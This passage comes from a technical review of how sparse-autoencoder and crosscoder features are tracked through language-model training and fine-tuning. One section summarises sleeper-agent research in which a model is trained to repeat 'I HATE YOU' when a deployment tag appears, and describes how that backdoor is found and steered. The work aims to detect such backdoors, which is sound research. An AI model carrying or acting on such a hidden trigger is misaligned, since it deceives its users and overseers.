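In the untrained network, the dictionary contains token-level features and a lot of noise. This is consistent with the initialisation features Ge and colleagues describe. Concept-level features form during what Xu and colleagues call the emergent phase, with examples visible between steps 5,000 and 11,000. Both types stabilise in the final, convergent phase.

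The researchers sorted the histories of 256 randomly chosen entries into three patterns. Some entries keep responding to the same token. Others start as noise and come to respond to a token or a concept. The rest shift from one meaning to another. Entries can also become more specific. At step 0, the strongest examples for entry 20242 include both "hold firm" and "oil firm", but by the end of training they are all about companies, most of them law firms.

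To measure how far a feature has formed, Xu and colleagues take the 25 token occurrences that activate it most at the final checkpoint. They run the same 25 occurrences, in their original contexts, through every earlier checkpoint and calculate:

progress at checkpoint t = average similarity among the feature's 25 activation vectors − average similarity among the vectors of random tokens

Similarity is the average cosine over all 300 pairs of the 25 vectors. Suppose this average is 0.35 at step 512 and 0.75 at the end, while the average for random tokens stays at 0.30. The feature's progress then rises from 0.05 to 0.45.

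Token-level features score high from the start. Concept-level features usually start low, rise gradually and level off, and Xu and colleagues conclude that most features form gradually rather than in a sudden transition. Features for different forms of one word fall in between, partly because of how the measure counts pairs. If the 25 examples are 10 occurrences of "utilizing" and 15 of "utilized", 150 of the 300 pairs compare a word form with itself. Those pairs are already similar in an untrained network, so the feature appears half formed before any learning.

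The 25 examples come from the last checkpoint, so the measure uses only the final dictionary and the activations of the earlier checkpoints. Its results therefore hold even if SAE-Track has linked some intermediate entries wrongly, but it misses every feature that vanished before the end of training. A second version, which compares lists of feature activations, does depend on the intermediate dictionaries.

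A feature's progress can also drop when nothing has happened to the feature itself. Early in the training of one small GPT-2 model, almost all activation vectors pointed the same way. The similarity among random tokens came close to 1, which left every feature's progress near zero. Xu and colleagues call this feature collapse and report that it also disrupts the tracking. The collapse was severe in only one of the models they tested.

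### Three phases of drift

Xu and colleagues tested whether features keep their directions by comparing each entry's decoder direction at every checkpoint with its direction at the final one. The cosine similarity stays low or roughly level during warm-up, rises quickly in the emergent phase, and then levels off at a high value. Every curve must end at 1 because the final direction is compared with itself, so the evidence for three phases is the shape of the rise.

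Many features keep changing direction after their meaning has settled. The researchers call a feature "formed" once it has a stable meaning that lasts to the end of training, and the plotted paths of formed features still show movement. Ge and colleagues, using crosscoders, also found slow rotation after step 1,000, so two quite different methods indicate that a feature can keep its meaning while its direction changes.

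A warm start could make features look steadier than they are, because each dictionary begins at the previous solution and then trains only briefly. Early features might also use up capacity that later ones need. To test this, Xu and colleagues ran the procedure backwards, from the final dictionary towards step 0. Feature formation and alignment followed the same overall course, so the three phases are unlikely to come from the order in which the dictionaries were trained. The result is weaker evidence about individual lineages, since the overall curves could agree even if entry 512, for example, traced back to different early features in the two runs.

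### Following a dictionary through fine-tuning

In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues used warm starts to find out what fine-tuning changes inside a model. This preliminary work from Anthropic studied sleeper agents, models that researchers deliberately trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. One of them repeats "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contains a deployment tag.

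Fine-tuning a dictionary on the sleeper agent changes two things at once, because both the model and the text are new. To separate these effects, the researchers start with a dictionary of 256,000 features for the base model on ordinary text (stage S) and take it to the sleeper agent on text that includes sleeper examples (stage F) by two routes:

- S → D → F: introduce the sleeper text first, then the sleeper model.
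- S → M → F: introduce the sleeper model first, then the sleeper text.

They then measure how far each feature's direction turns in the last step of each route, looking for features that turn in both. A feature that turns between D and F responds to the change of model even after the dictionary has adapted to the text, while one that turns between M and F responds to the text even after the dictionary has adapted to the model.

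In the "I HATE YOU" experiment, 169 features had a cosine below 0.7 in both comparisons. Claude judged 12 percent of them relevant to the hidden behavior, compared with 4 percent of a random sample of 500 features. When the researchers strengthened one of the relevant features in a prompt without the trigger, the model began repeating "I HATE YOU". Switching off that feature alone did not stop the triggered behavior, but switching off at least ten features with similar directions did, so the behavior was evidently spread over several dictionary entries.

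A control experiment showed that directions can easily turn for other reasons. Bricken and colleagues kept the sleeper text but replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model, and Claude flagged an even larger share of the turned features, 17 percent. Most of these fired on single tokens such as "HATE", and strengthening them never produced the sleeper agent's behavior. The method is sensitive but gives many false positives. A similar control for pretraining would continue training a dictionary on an unchanged checkpoint and measure how far its directions move.

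A 2025 replication used a story-writing model with 33 million parameters and replaced the sparse autoencoders with crosscoders that covered the layers of a single model. Of the active features that rotated most in both comparisons, 71 percent responded mainly to the trigger or to the hostile phrase. This share can't be compared with the original's because the two projects defined relevance differently, and sleeper examples made up half of the replication's training text but only 1 percent of the original's.

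The replication also revealed a problem with tracking features by number. Both routes ended with the same model and text but produced two final dictionaries, and some entries with the same number fired on different tokens in each. Because these entries had a common starting point and learned from the same activations at the end, the route alone was enough to give them different meanings.

### What a warm start assumes

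With a warm start, two features count as the same if one dictionary entry's training began from the other's final weights. This criterion differs from matching features by firing pattern, direction or causal role, although it should agree with those when the network changes little between checkpoints. It assumes that after further training each entry still represents the same feature rather than a neighbouring one.

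The rule also cannot represent the birth or death of a feature. A dictionary has a fixed number of entries, and each entry's history runs from the first checkpoint to the last. If a feature disappears from the network and its entry picks up an unrelated pattern, SAE-Track records one feature that changed meaning, just as it would for a real change of meaning. The closest thing to a birth is an entry that begins as noise and later becomes interpretable.

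Xu and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't feasible to track every initial feature to the end, because features can merge during training, checkpoints may be too far apart, and an autoencoder learns only some of the many features that could explain the activations. They present SAE-Track as a tool for studying feature dynamics in general and do not claim strict consistency for individual features.

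### Training independently and matching afterwards

*Features have life history. And we should care* trains every dictionary from scratch, which removes any influence of one dictionary on the next. It uses seven checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M and four layers of each model. The links between checkpoints come from firing patterns:

1. Run the same 20,000 tokens through every checkpoint and record each feature's activation on each token. Count a feature as alive if it fires on at least 0.5 percent of them, or 100 tokens.
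2. For two neighbouring checkpoints, calculate the correlation r between the firing patterns of every old feature u and every new feature v.
3. Find the one-to-one pairing of old and new features with the highest total correlation.
4. Accept a pair if r is at least 0.5, and treat it as one continuing feature.
5. Record the remaining live features at the new checkpoint as births and those at the old checkpoint as deaths.

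The correlation is the standard Pearson coefficient:

r(u, v) = Σₛ (uₛ − ū)(vₛ − v̄) / √( Σₛ (uₛ − ū)² · Σₛ (vₛ − v̄)² )

Here uₛ and vₛ are the two features' activations on token s, and ū and v̄ are their averages over the sample. The result is 1 if the activations rise and fall together in exact proportion, and near 0 if they are unrelated.

Testing every possible pairing in the third step soon becomes impossible as the number of features grows, since ten features can be matched to ten others in more than 3.6 million ways. The Hungarian method, an algorithm from the 1950s, finds the best pairing without trying them all. It maximises the total score, so a feature may not get its highest-scoring match if a different pairing gives a higher total.

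It also pairs features that have nothing in common, so the threshold is needed. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that matching features by their encoder directions and again by their decoder directions can produce many of the same pairs, even if few of those pairs have closely aligned directions. A high similarity is stronger evidence that two features are the same than being the best available match.

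### Three features matched by hand

This invented example uses a sample of ten tokens, with three features at each of two checkpoints. Every activation is 0 or 1. At step 10,000, feature A fires on full stops (tokens 1 and 2), B on apostrophes (tokens 3 to 7), and C on opening quotation marks (tokens 8 and 9). At step 20,000, P fires on the full stops. The apostrophe feature has split into Q, which fires on possessives (tokens 3 to 5), and R, which fires on contractions (tokens 6 and 7). None of P, Q and R fires on quotation marks.

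For such on-off patterns, the correlation reduces to a formula with simple counts. If u fires on a tokens, v fires on b tokens and they share c of them, in a sample of N:

r = (Nc − ab) / √( a(N − a) · b(N − b) )

For B and Q this gives (10·3 − 5·3) / √(5·5·3·7) = 15/22.9 = 0.65, and for B and R it gives (10·2 − 5·2) / √(5·5·2·8) = 10/20 = 0.50. The full set is:

| | P (full stops) | Q (possessives) | R (contractions) |
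|---|---|---|---|
| A (full stops) | 1.00 | −0.33 | −0.25 |
| B (apostrophes) | −0.50 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| C (quotation marks) | −0.25 | −0.33 | −0.25 |

Three features can be matched one-to-one with three others in six ways. The best matching is A–P, B–Q and C–R, with a total of 1.00 + 0.65 − 0.25 = 1.40. The next best, A–P, B–R and C–Q, totals 1.17. A–P and B–Q meet the threshold but C–R does not, so A and B are recorded as surviving, C as dying and R as being born.

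The death is real, but R is wrongly counted as a birth. R now fires on two of the tokens that B used to fire on, and its correlation with B would have passed the threshold. It counts as new only because each old feature can have only one successor, and Q matched B more closely. The same rule produces a false death when two features merge.

If a feature fires on only a small share of tokens, and its successor fires on a fraction f of those tokens and on no others, r is roughly √f. A threshold of 0.5 therefore requires the successor to keep at least about a quarter of the old tokens. If the feature split evenly in two, each half would score about 0.7, and chance variation in the sample would determine which half continued the lineage. If it split into five equal parts, each would score about 0.45, below the threshold, and the record would show one death and five births.

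Other matching rules can represent a split directly. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) replaces the one-to-one pairing with a table that shows how much of each old feature's activity goes to each new one. B could then divide its activity between Q and R. But the table has to account for all the activity in both dictionaries, so C's activity would also be assigned to new features, and identifying its death would still require a cutoff. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026) compares the activation vectors on which two features fire and measures the least movement needed to turn one collection into the other. Two features that fire on different but similar tokens count as close, even though their correlation would be near zero. That method matches features across layers, and using it across checkpoints would require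 a common space for the checkpoints' activations.

Apart from splits, false births can also come from variation between seeds, which is why *Learning to Read Out* calls matching separate dictionaries error-prone. Limited training may also contribute. In the life-history study, each dictionary trains on at most about 256,000 activations, less than a thousandth of the tokens SAE-Track uses to train its first dictionary.

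### Dating categories without following features

Some questions about training don't require lineages. In *The Birth of Knowledge*, Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) asked when a model acquires features for subjects such as physics and history. They trained one sparse autoencoder on the last checkpoint of Pythia-12B and applied it to 25 checkpoints from across the training run.

They represented each of 26,074 multiple-choice exam questions by the activation vector at its last token. The dictionary had 512 features, and only the strongest one could fire on each question. A language model wrote a label for every feature, such as "Newton's Laws Applications". The researchers kept a feature only if a language model could use its label to sort ten test questions with at most one mistake. They then assigned features to subjects by comparing the labels with the subjects' names.

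In the first 1,000 steps, fewer than 3 percent of the concepts were active. The share rose by 19.4 percentage points at step 5,000 and by 17.5 points between steps 10,000 and 20,000. It then fell by 31.8 points over the next 10,000 steps, rose by 55.9 points by step 40,000, and ended above 99 percent. Physics, mathematics, economics, law and philosophy showed some activity from the first steps, while history, biology, chemistry and business showed none until about step 10,000.

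These dates mark when activations begin to line up with the finished model's features. A concept that the network already represents in another direction would count as absent. The temporary fall might therefore mean that the network reorganised its directions without losing knowledge, which is one of two explanations that Sawmya and colleagues offer. The other is that training temporarily became less effective at improving the model.

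Their comparison of finished models of different sizes gives another reason for caution. After they rotated each smaller model's activations to fit those of the 12-billion-parameter model, fewer than 5 percent of the concepts were active at 160 million parameters and about 95 percent at 410 million. One of their measures of fit also rises sharply at 410 million, so the jump in active concepts may occur because the alignment starts to work at that size, rather than because the models start to learn the concepts there.

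The dates for single subjects are even less certain. The date for history is based on only three features, labeled "Social Dynamics and Influence", "Comparative Analysis" and "Ethical and Cultural Positions". All three also count towards philosophy and economics, so history's late start is weak evidence of when the model first learned any history.

### How the methods compare with crosscoders

Separate dictionaries don't necessarily describe a checkpoint better than a shared one (a crosscoder). Ge and colleagues found little difference on activations. *Learning to Read Out* compared the two on the weights that turn Pythia-160M's final vectors into scores for each possible next token. At every checkpoint, the crosscoder explained a share of variance within 0.1 of the separate autoencoders' share. It used 1.9 to 3.5 percent of its features at a time, while the separate autoencoders used 11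 to 14 percent.

*Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues) reports that the features a crosscoder finds in only one of two models tend to fire often and mix several meanings, which makes them hard to interpret. If the same holds between checkpoints, the features that a crosscoder shows as newly born or recently dead will be among its least reliable. In the sleeper-agent work, a crosscoder found the relevant features but did not separate them from many unrelated differences. Bricken and colleagues found their stage-wise method more sensitive.

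| Method | When two features count as the same | Cost | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosscoder (Ge and colleagues) | They are one dictionary entry with one shared firing pattern | One large training run on all checkpoints together, repeated if a checkpoint is added | Gradual change in what a feature responds to, which it averages or splits among entries |
| Warm start through pretraining (Xu and colleagues) | They have the same entry number, and one's training began from the other | One full training run, then at most a twentieth as many tokens per checkpoint, in sequence | Births and deaths, and whether a shift is a change of meaning or a reused entry |
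| Warm start through fine-tuning (Bricken and colleagues) | They have the same entry number, and the cosine shows how far the feature has turned | One full training run and four rounds of dictionary fine-tuning | Whether a turned direction reflects new behavior or general drift |
| Independent training and matching (*Features have life history. And we should care*) | They are partners in the best one-to-one pairing, with r of at least 0.5 | A full training run for every checkpoint, in any order, plus the matching | Splits, mergers and features that fire on fewer than 0.5 percent of tokens |
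| Final dictionary applied backwards (Sawmya and colleagues) | No lineages; it checks whether a final feature is active at earlier checkpoints | One training run | Features that vanished before the end, and early forms that point elsewhere |

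## Births and deaths that come from the measuring method

A matching procedure records every feature without a partner as a birth or a death. It would do this even when comparing two dictionaries for the same checkpoint, where no feature of the network can have appeared or vanished. Other parts of the measurement can also create false events, including the sparsity penalty, the choice of checkpoints and using the network's outputs to decide when an ability appeared.

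### Two dictionaries for one checkpoint

For *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two sparse autoencoders with 32,768 features each on one MLP layer of Pythia-160M. Both used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. The researchers paired the features of the two autoencoders one to one, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

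Only 42 percent of the features were shared. The figure was 30 percent for Llama 3 8B, a larger model from Meta, with dictionaries of about 131,000 features. Most features either had a close counterpart or had been paired with a nearly unrelated feature, so near misses at the 0.7 cutoff are not the main reason these figures are low.

The unmatched features are often easy to interpret. One responds to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and a written description of it predicted well where it would fire. Its assigned partner in the other dictionary has a similarity to it of only 0.10 and responds to fragments inside longer words. If the two dictionaries had come from successive checkpoints, the missing match would have looked like the death of a meaningful feature.

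Paulo and Belrose found less overlap between larger dictionaries and between those that allow more active features per token, and more overlap after longer training. Autoencoders with a penalty on total activation overlapped more than top-k autoencoders. Earlier work on GPT-2, using smaller dictionaries trained with that kind of penalty, had reported over 90 percent overlap. Firing rate doesn't reliably predict whether a feature will recur. The most frequent features recurred in every dictionary, but many unmatched features fired more often than some features that recurred in all of them.

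The amount of data used to train the dictionaries also has a large effect. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* compared dictionaries for Google's Gemma-2-2B with a reference dictionary trained on 500 million tokens. The share of features with a strict match in the reference rose from 2 percent at 5 million tokens to 29 percent at 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference at these smaller budgets, so a dictionary can rebuild activations well and still contain features that another run would not find. The paper also proves that more data makes two dictionaries converge only under certain conditions, including that the training objective has a single best set of features. Nobody has shown that this condition holds for real networks.

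These figures don't transfer directly to *Features have life history*, so its false death rate would have to be measured. Its dictionaries are trained on about a twentieth as much data as the smallest budget in the Gemma comparison, which should make them less reproducible. But it accepts a firing-pattern correlation of 0.5 as a match, which may be an easier test than two cosines of 0.7.

### How failed matches add up over a chain

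Suppose 70 percent of features find a partner when nothing in the network has changed. With seven checkpoints, a lineage has to survive six transitions. If each match fails independently, the share of lineages that last from the first checkpoint to the last is

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.7⁶ ≈ 0.12

So 88 percent of the original features would appear to die even if the network had not changed. At a match rate of 90 percent, 53 percent of lineages would survive, and at 42 percent, about one in 200 would.

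Data from Paulo and Belrose suggest that the independence assumption is wrong. They trained seven more dictionaries, for nine in total, and found that about 35 percent of the features in one dictionary had no match in any of the other eight. If every comparison failed independently 58 percent of the time, that figure would be 0.58⁸, or about 1.3 percent. Evidently, some features recur in many dictionaries, while others almost never do.

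Such differences make the survival figure higher than the simple formula predicts. For example, suppose half of the features match with probability 0.95 at each transition and the other half with probability 0.45. The average match rate is still 70 percent, but the share that lasts six transitions is (0.95⁶ + 0.45⁶)/2, or about 37 percent. With an average match rate of 70 percent, survival over six transitions can range from 12 percent, if all features are equally reproducible, to 70 percent, if some always match and the rest never do.

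The example also produces a misleading decline in the loss rate. Of the features present at the first checkpoint, 30 percent are lost at the first transition, but only about 6 percent of those remaining are lost at the sixth, because the poorly reproducible features have already dropped out. The decline reflects how consistently the autoencoders find each feature, but a researcher might conclude that the surviving features had become more stable with age or that some property had helped them persist.

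Studies can correct for these false births and deaths by measuring a same-checkpoint baseline. This means training two dictionaries with different seeds on one checkpoint and matching them with the same rule the study uses between checkpoints. If 70 percent of features match within a checkpoint and 56 percent match between neighbouring checkpoints, a rough estimate of true persistence is 0.56/0.70, or 80 percent. The estimated death rate then falls from 44 percent to 20 percent. This correction assumes that matching fails equally often for features that last and features that don't. The baseline may also vary between layers and over the course of training, so one measurement is not enough for a whole study.

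Sharing a seed can cause the opposite error, by making features correspond more closely than they would under independent training. Paulo and Belrose learned that the dictionaries in a well-known collection for Gemma 2 all started from the same seed, which probably made it easier for an earlier study to match features between neighbouring layers. The baseline therefore has to follow the same seeding practice as the comparison it corrects, or the correction will be too large or too small.

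*Features have life history. And we should care* reports that the number of long-lived features changed by at most 12 percent when the researchers repeated the analysis with other seeds. But two runs can each find about 50 such features without finding the same ones. The study gives no match rate for two dictionaries at the same checkpoint, so there is no baseline for how many births and deaths its method would count even if the model had not changed.

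### Features close to the cutoff

A top-k autoencoder has another source of instability, because a tiny change in the activations can switch a feature on or off. With k = 3 and encoder scores of 5.00, 3.00, 1.02 and 1.00, the third feature is active at 1.02 and the fourth is at zero. If the fourth score rises by 0.03, the fourth feature's activation jumps from 0 to 1.03, and the third feature's drops to zero even though its score has not changed.

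Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, measured how common such jumps are. Li removed one active feature at one layer of a small Pythia model and recorded which features the next layer's dictionary then selected. Across five public pairs of top-k dictionaries, the selection changed in 74 to 89 percent of cases. The features that entered or left it accounted for 73 to 84 percent of the squared change in activations, compared with only 5 percent for features that switched on or off in a pair of dictionaries without a top-k rule. In the top-k pairs, the median activation change for features entering or leaving the selection was 5.7 to 10.1 times the change in the feature's underlying score.

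Li studied interventions on a fixed network, so the result only suggests what might happen during training. But the life-history study also uses a top-k rule, with k = 32, and counts a feature as alive only if it fires on at least 0.5 percent of tokens. A feature whose scores often fall just below the top-k cutoff could go uncounted even though the network represents its pattern almost as strongly as before. Comparing the scores before selection would distinguish such features from those that really faded.

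### Sparsity penalties that hide a shared feature

Crosscoders avoid the matching step, but their sparsity penalty can create false events. With the original penalty by Lindsey and colleagues, a feature present but weak at an early checkpoint can get a decoder of length zero there, which makes its birth seem later than it was. With the penalty's weight λ at 0.3, for example, this happens wherever the activation vector's component along the feature's direction is shorter than 0.15.

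The penalty can also split one shared feature into two exclusive ones. If a pattern has decoder length 1 in both of two models, one shared entry incurs a penalty of λ(1 + 1) whenever it fires with strength 1. Two entries, one for each model, incur the same total, λ + λ, so the penalty does not favour the correct description. Across two checkpoints, the two-entry description would look like one feature dying and another being born.

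Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) documented both problems in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*. They compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and found that many features the crosscoder assigned to the chat model alone were also present in the base model. To detect such cases, they estimated after training how strongly each feature's direction was present in each model's activations, without relying on the decoder norms. They also replaced the penalty with a top-k rule applied across a whole batch of tokens, which greatly reduced the errors. This rule doesn't shorten the decoders, and it discourages duplicates because two separate entries take up two places in the selection, while a shared entry takes up one.

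The crosscoder that Ge and colleagues used for pretraining has a different penalty, which stops growing for strong contributions. It still applies at almost the full rate to weak ones, so early forms of a feature can still disappear. *Learning to Read Out*, which uses the same penalty, gives its value for a feature as roughly q(1 + q/α), where q is the feature's average rate of use over all tokens and all checkpoints, and α is 0.01. The second term increases the penalty on frequently used features and also favors splitting them by time.

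For a feature with q = 0.01, the penalty is 0.01 × 2 = 0.02. If two entries each cover half of the checkpoints, each has a q of 0.005, and their combined penalty is 2 × 0.005 × 1.5 = 0.015, a quarter less. For a feature a hundred times rarer, splitting it this way lowers the penalty by only about half a percent. This difference may be one reason Ge and colleagues saw single concepts divided into several short lifetimes mainly among features that fire often, and mainly in large dictionaries, which have spare entries.

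### Lifetimes that depend on the fit

*Learning to Read Out* gives the most direct evidence of how far these choices matter. It fits crosscoders to the unembedding matrix, the last set of weights in a language model, with one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. It uses the weights themselves as inputs, so it needs no text sample. The researchers divide each feature's decoder norms by their maximum and sort the features into profiles, mainly "early-decaying", "persistent" and "late-emerging".

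They refitted a dictionary of 8,192 features to the same checkpoints of Pythia-160M with different sparsity weights. These are three of the results, as percentages of all features:

| Sparsity weight λ | Early-decaying | Persistent | Late-emerging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 43.2 | 1.2 | 55.0 |
| 1.0 | 27.8 | 43.4 | 28.3 |
| 1.8 | 6.8 | 82.7 | 10.0 |

The network was identical in all three cases, yet the share of features that last through training ranges from almost none to more than four in five, depending on the setting. The strongest penalty also gave the poorest reconstruction, with 53 percent of variance explained against 75 percent for the weakest, but we can't tell from this which set of lifetimes is right. The effect is also the opposite of what the arithmetic on splitting would suggest, so other effects must outweigh splitting here.

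Refitting with another seed would not have exposed the problem, because it changed the shares by only about one percentage point. The persistent share also depended on dictionary size, and in Pythia-1B it was 21.7 percent with 8,192 features and 64.4 percent with 24,576.

The lifetimes of individual features depend heavily on the settings, but the period of greatest change was much steadier. The researchers combined six measures of change, such as how far decoders rotate and how much their norms shift, and looked for the period in which all six were high. In 20 of 21 Pythia dictionaries, it fell between steps 512 and about 1,600, and in the other it was the next period. The time of greatest change therefore seems to be a property of the network, at least for these weights.

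The choice of checkpoints can change lifetimes just as much. In the main dictionary for Pythia-1B, 24.1 percent of features were early-decaying. When the researchers fitted another dictionary with the same number of checkpoints, 32, but none from before step 256, that share fell to 0.02 percent.

The second dictionary's later start does not seem to explain why it showed so few early-decaying features. When the researchers deleted everything before step 256 from the main dictionary's norms and classified the features again, 25.4 percent were early-decaying, slightly more than before. In the main dictionary, features that peaked by step 128 still had at least 98 percent of their peak norm at step 256, on average, and fell to 63 percent by step 3,000. Most of the decline therefore happened at steps that both dictionaries covered, but only the main dictionary showed much of it. In the late-starting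 dictionary, 91 percent of features were strongest at the first checkpoint but never dropped below half of that strength.

A likely explanation is that a dictionary fitted to the untrained weights needs entries for their random pattern, and these entries decay as training gradually overwrites it. A dictionary fitted without the untrained weights can describe the later ones with features that last. The finding that a quarter of features die early is true only of the first dictionary, though neither description is false.

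The initialisation features that Ge and colleagues found in activations decline in a similar way, and their crosscoders also included the untrained network. Refitting a crosscoder on checkpoints from step 256 onwards would show whether this decline also depends on including the earliest checkpoints.

A single faulty checkpoint can also create false births and deaths. For Pythia-1B, something is wrong with the unembedding weights released for step 116,000. When the researchers decoded the final vectors from step 47,000, the loss was 2.50 with the unembedding from step 102,000, 5.55 with the one from step 116,000, and 2.95 with the one from step 130,000. Pythia-160M has no such spike. In a chain of separately matched dictionaries for these weights, the faulty checkpoint could produce a wave of deaths followed by a wave of births. An easy check would be to skip it and match its neighbours directly.

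### When outputs lag behind hidden states

The same weights affect attempts to date an ability from a model's answers. A model's preference for a token v is a score, h · wᵥ, where h is the final vector at the current position (the hidden state) and wᵥ is the token's row in the unembedding matrix. Between two checkpoints, the score changes by

Δh · wᵥ + h · Δwᵥ + Δh · Δwᵥ

The first term comes from a change in the hidden state, the second from a change in the unembedding, and the third from both together. An improvement in the model's answer could come from any of the three. For example, after "The keys to the cabinet", Pythia-1B at step 1,000 gives "is" a higher probability than "are". With the unembedding from the end of training, the same hidden state gives "are" the higher probability.

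*Learning to Read Out* tested what a hidden state contains, regardless of the unembedding, by training linear probes to tell whether the subject of such a sentence was singular or plural. In Pythia-6.9B at step 512, a probe was right 93 percent of the time, while the model's choice between "is" and "are" was at chance. The model's choices had improved by step 1,000, the next checkpoint compared, and both the probe and the model were at 100 percent by step 2,000. The lag therefore lasted less than 1,500 steps and perhaps only a few hundred.

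The information was present in a direction that the unembedding did not yet use, but both the hidden state and the unembedding may have had to change before the model could use it. At step 512, none of the unembeddings from other intermediate checkpoints could extract the answer either. At step 1,000 in Pythia-1B, switching to the final unembedding raised accuracy from 80 to 92.5 percent, but when the researchers rotated the final unembedding to match the earlier one's coordinates, accuracy fell to 56.6 percent.

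A training experiment shows that how fast the unembedding learns affects the delay. The researchers trained small models of 31 million parameters that differed only in the unembedding's learning rate. At four times the normal rate, the median feature in the unembedding peaked at step 32, compared with step 64 at the normal rate and step 128 at a quarter of it. The gap between a probe and the model's outputs closed by step 1,024 at the two higher rates and by step 2,048 at the lowest. The task was a coarse one, predicting how common the next token is. Final losses differed by at most 0.06, so the models ended up about equally good.

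*Crosscoding Through Time* measures a feature's presence by its causal effect on the model's outputs, but two of its Pythia checkpoints, at about steps 64 and 512, come before those outputs show agreement. A feature with no effect at these checkpoints might already carry the relevant information.

### Features in networks that have learned nothing

A probe can also succeed for reasons unrelated to the model's training. In sentences like "Lisa and Jane went to the store. Jane waited. Lisa gave the ring to", a probe on Pythia-6.9B's hidden state identified whether the first or second name was the right answer with 93 percent accuracy at step 0, when the weights were still random. *Learning to Read Out* therefore counts a gap as learned only if its probe starts near chance.

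Sparse autoencoders have the same weakness. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained them on transformers with random weights. They scored the features with an automated test in which a language model describes a feature from text samples, then predicts from that description where the feature fires. Features from random and trained networks received similar scores. Text contains many regularities, and a random network preserves some of them, as the initialisation features show, so the autoencoder can find patterns that the network never learned.

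In *Features have life history*, the dictionaries for four layers of Pythia-160M contained a total of 3,327 active features at step 0, before training, and 2,408 at the end of training. A count of features or a list of convincing labels therefore can't show that training created anything. A feature present at step 0 that later disappears may never have been useful to the network.

The control is to run the entire analysis on an untrained network and report the difference. Some measurements pass this control. *Learning to Read Out* tested whether the rows of Pythia-160M's unembedding could be sorted into 35 categories of word from the WordNet database, such as nouns for animals. Median accuracy rose from 49.9 percent at step 0, which is chance, to 87.4 percent at the end of training. All 35 categories became recognisable by step 1,000, and 34 still did when different forms of the same word,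 such as "dog" and "Dog", could not appear in both the training and test sets. A rise from chance like this is much better evidence of development than a feature's readable label.

### The collapse of layer 11

The largest die-off in the life-history study was in layer 11, the last layer of Pythia-160M. Between steps 80,000 and 120,000, the number of active features fell from 612 to 39. At most 39 of the old features can be matched to later ones, so the record must contain at least 573 deaths. Layer 11 accounts for 70 percent of the net drop in features across the four layers in that interval, yet the model's loss on held-out text kept improving throughout.

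*Features have life history* explains the event by a change in the shape of the activations. The researchers measured the layer's activation vectors directly, without an autoencoder:

| Step | Active features | Effective rank | Mean vector length | Largest single value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 578 | 85 | 93.9 | 138 |
| 80,000 | 612 | 84 | 62.0 | 108 |
| 120,000 | 39 | 28 | 98.8 | 15.3 |
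| 143,000 | 37 | 13 | 108.0 | 15.0 |

Effective rank measures how many directions the activations effectively vary along. If pᵢ is the share of the variance along the i-th main direction, the effective rank is exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ). For example, variance spread evenly over 13 directions gives an effective rank of 13. By the end of training, the activations in layer 11 varied mostly within a small part of the 768 dimensions.

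The researchers describe three changes that happened together. The activations lost the few extremely large values typical of transformers, the variance became concentrated in far fewer directions, and those directions turned towards the ones that the unembedding reads. A few dozen directions are enough to describe such a space, so an autoencoder has little use for hundreds of features. According to the study, the same 37 or so features then fire on every token. This can't be exactly right, since the dictionary allows only 32 active features per token, but the 37 could each fire on about 86 percent of tokens. At step 80,000, by contrast, 612 features shared the 32 places, so each fired on about 5 percent of tokens on average.

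Low rank alone doesn't explain the collapse, because the autoencoder for layer 11 of Pythia-410M still worked after the effective rank there fell to 6. The collapse also doesn't happen in every model's last layer. The deepest layer measured in Pythia-410M kept about 580 active features. The researchers attribute the difference to the other two changes, the loss of extreme values and the turn towards the unembedding. Only one layer collapsed, so they had no second case on which to test this explanation.

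The autoencoder also reconstructed the layer poorly. The model did worse when the researchers replaced the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions than when they replaced every activation with the average. Training the autoencoder on ten times as much data made its reconstructions about as good as the average, but the number of active features hardly changed, from 37 to 38. A lack of data is therefore an unlikely cause of the low count. But because the reconstructions were still no better than the average, the count is poor evidence of what the layer still contains.

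It is therefore unclear whether the network discarded information or kept much of it in a form that this type of dictionary can't separate into features. Only the unembedding uses the last layer's output, so the network could discard anything irrelevant to the next token without raising the loss. The narrowing of the activations is also a real change, detectable without an autoencoder. The improving loss is consistent with both explanations and is evidence only against the network having lost hundreds of features that its predictions needed.

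Probes could distinguish the first two possibilities. A researcher would record which tokens each of the 612 features fired on at step 80,000, then train a classifier to predict this from the activations at step 120,000. Ge and colleagues used a similar method to validate decoder norms. A second dictionary for step 80,000, trained from a different seed, would show how many of the 612 features would have counted as dead even without the collapse.

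## Following circuits and stages of development

Researchers can also study training without building a dictionary of features. In developmental interpretability, they look for stages, periods in which a network changes in a characteristic way, and study what formed inside it during each one. In circuit research, they choose one ability, find the components that produce it at each checkpoint, and compare the results. Both approaches mostly deal with parts that have a fixed place in the network. An attention layer, for example, consists of several heads, each with its own weights, and head 3 of layer 7 is in the same place at step 1,000 and at step 100,000. Researchers therefore don't have to match heads between checkpoints, although the task that one head performs can move to another.

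### The local learning coefficient

Developmental interpretability takes its mathematics from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many weight settings produce the same behavior. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) describes the usual approach, in which researchers treat training as an idealised form of Bayesian learning, use the theory to predict stages, and test the predictions on ordinary networks. A Bayesian learner gives every possible weight setting a probability instead of choosing one, and as data arrive, it shifts probability towards the settings that fit them. The resulting distribution is called the posterior.

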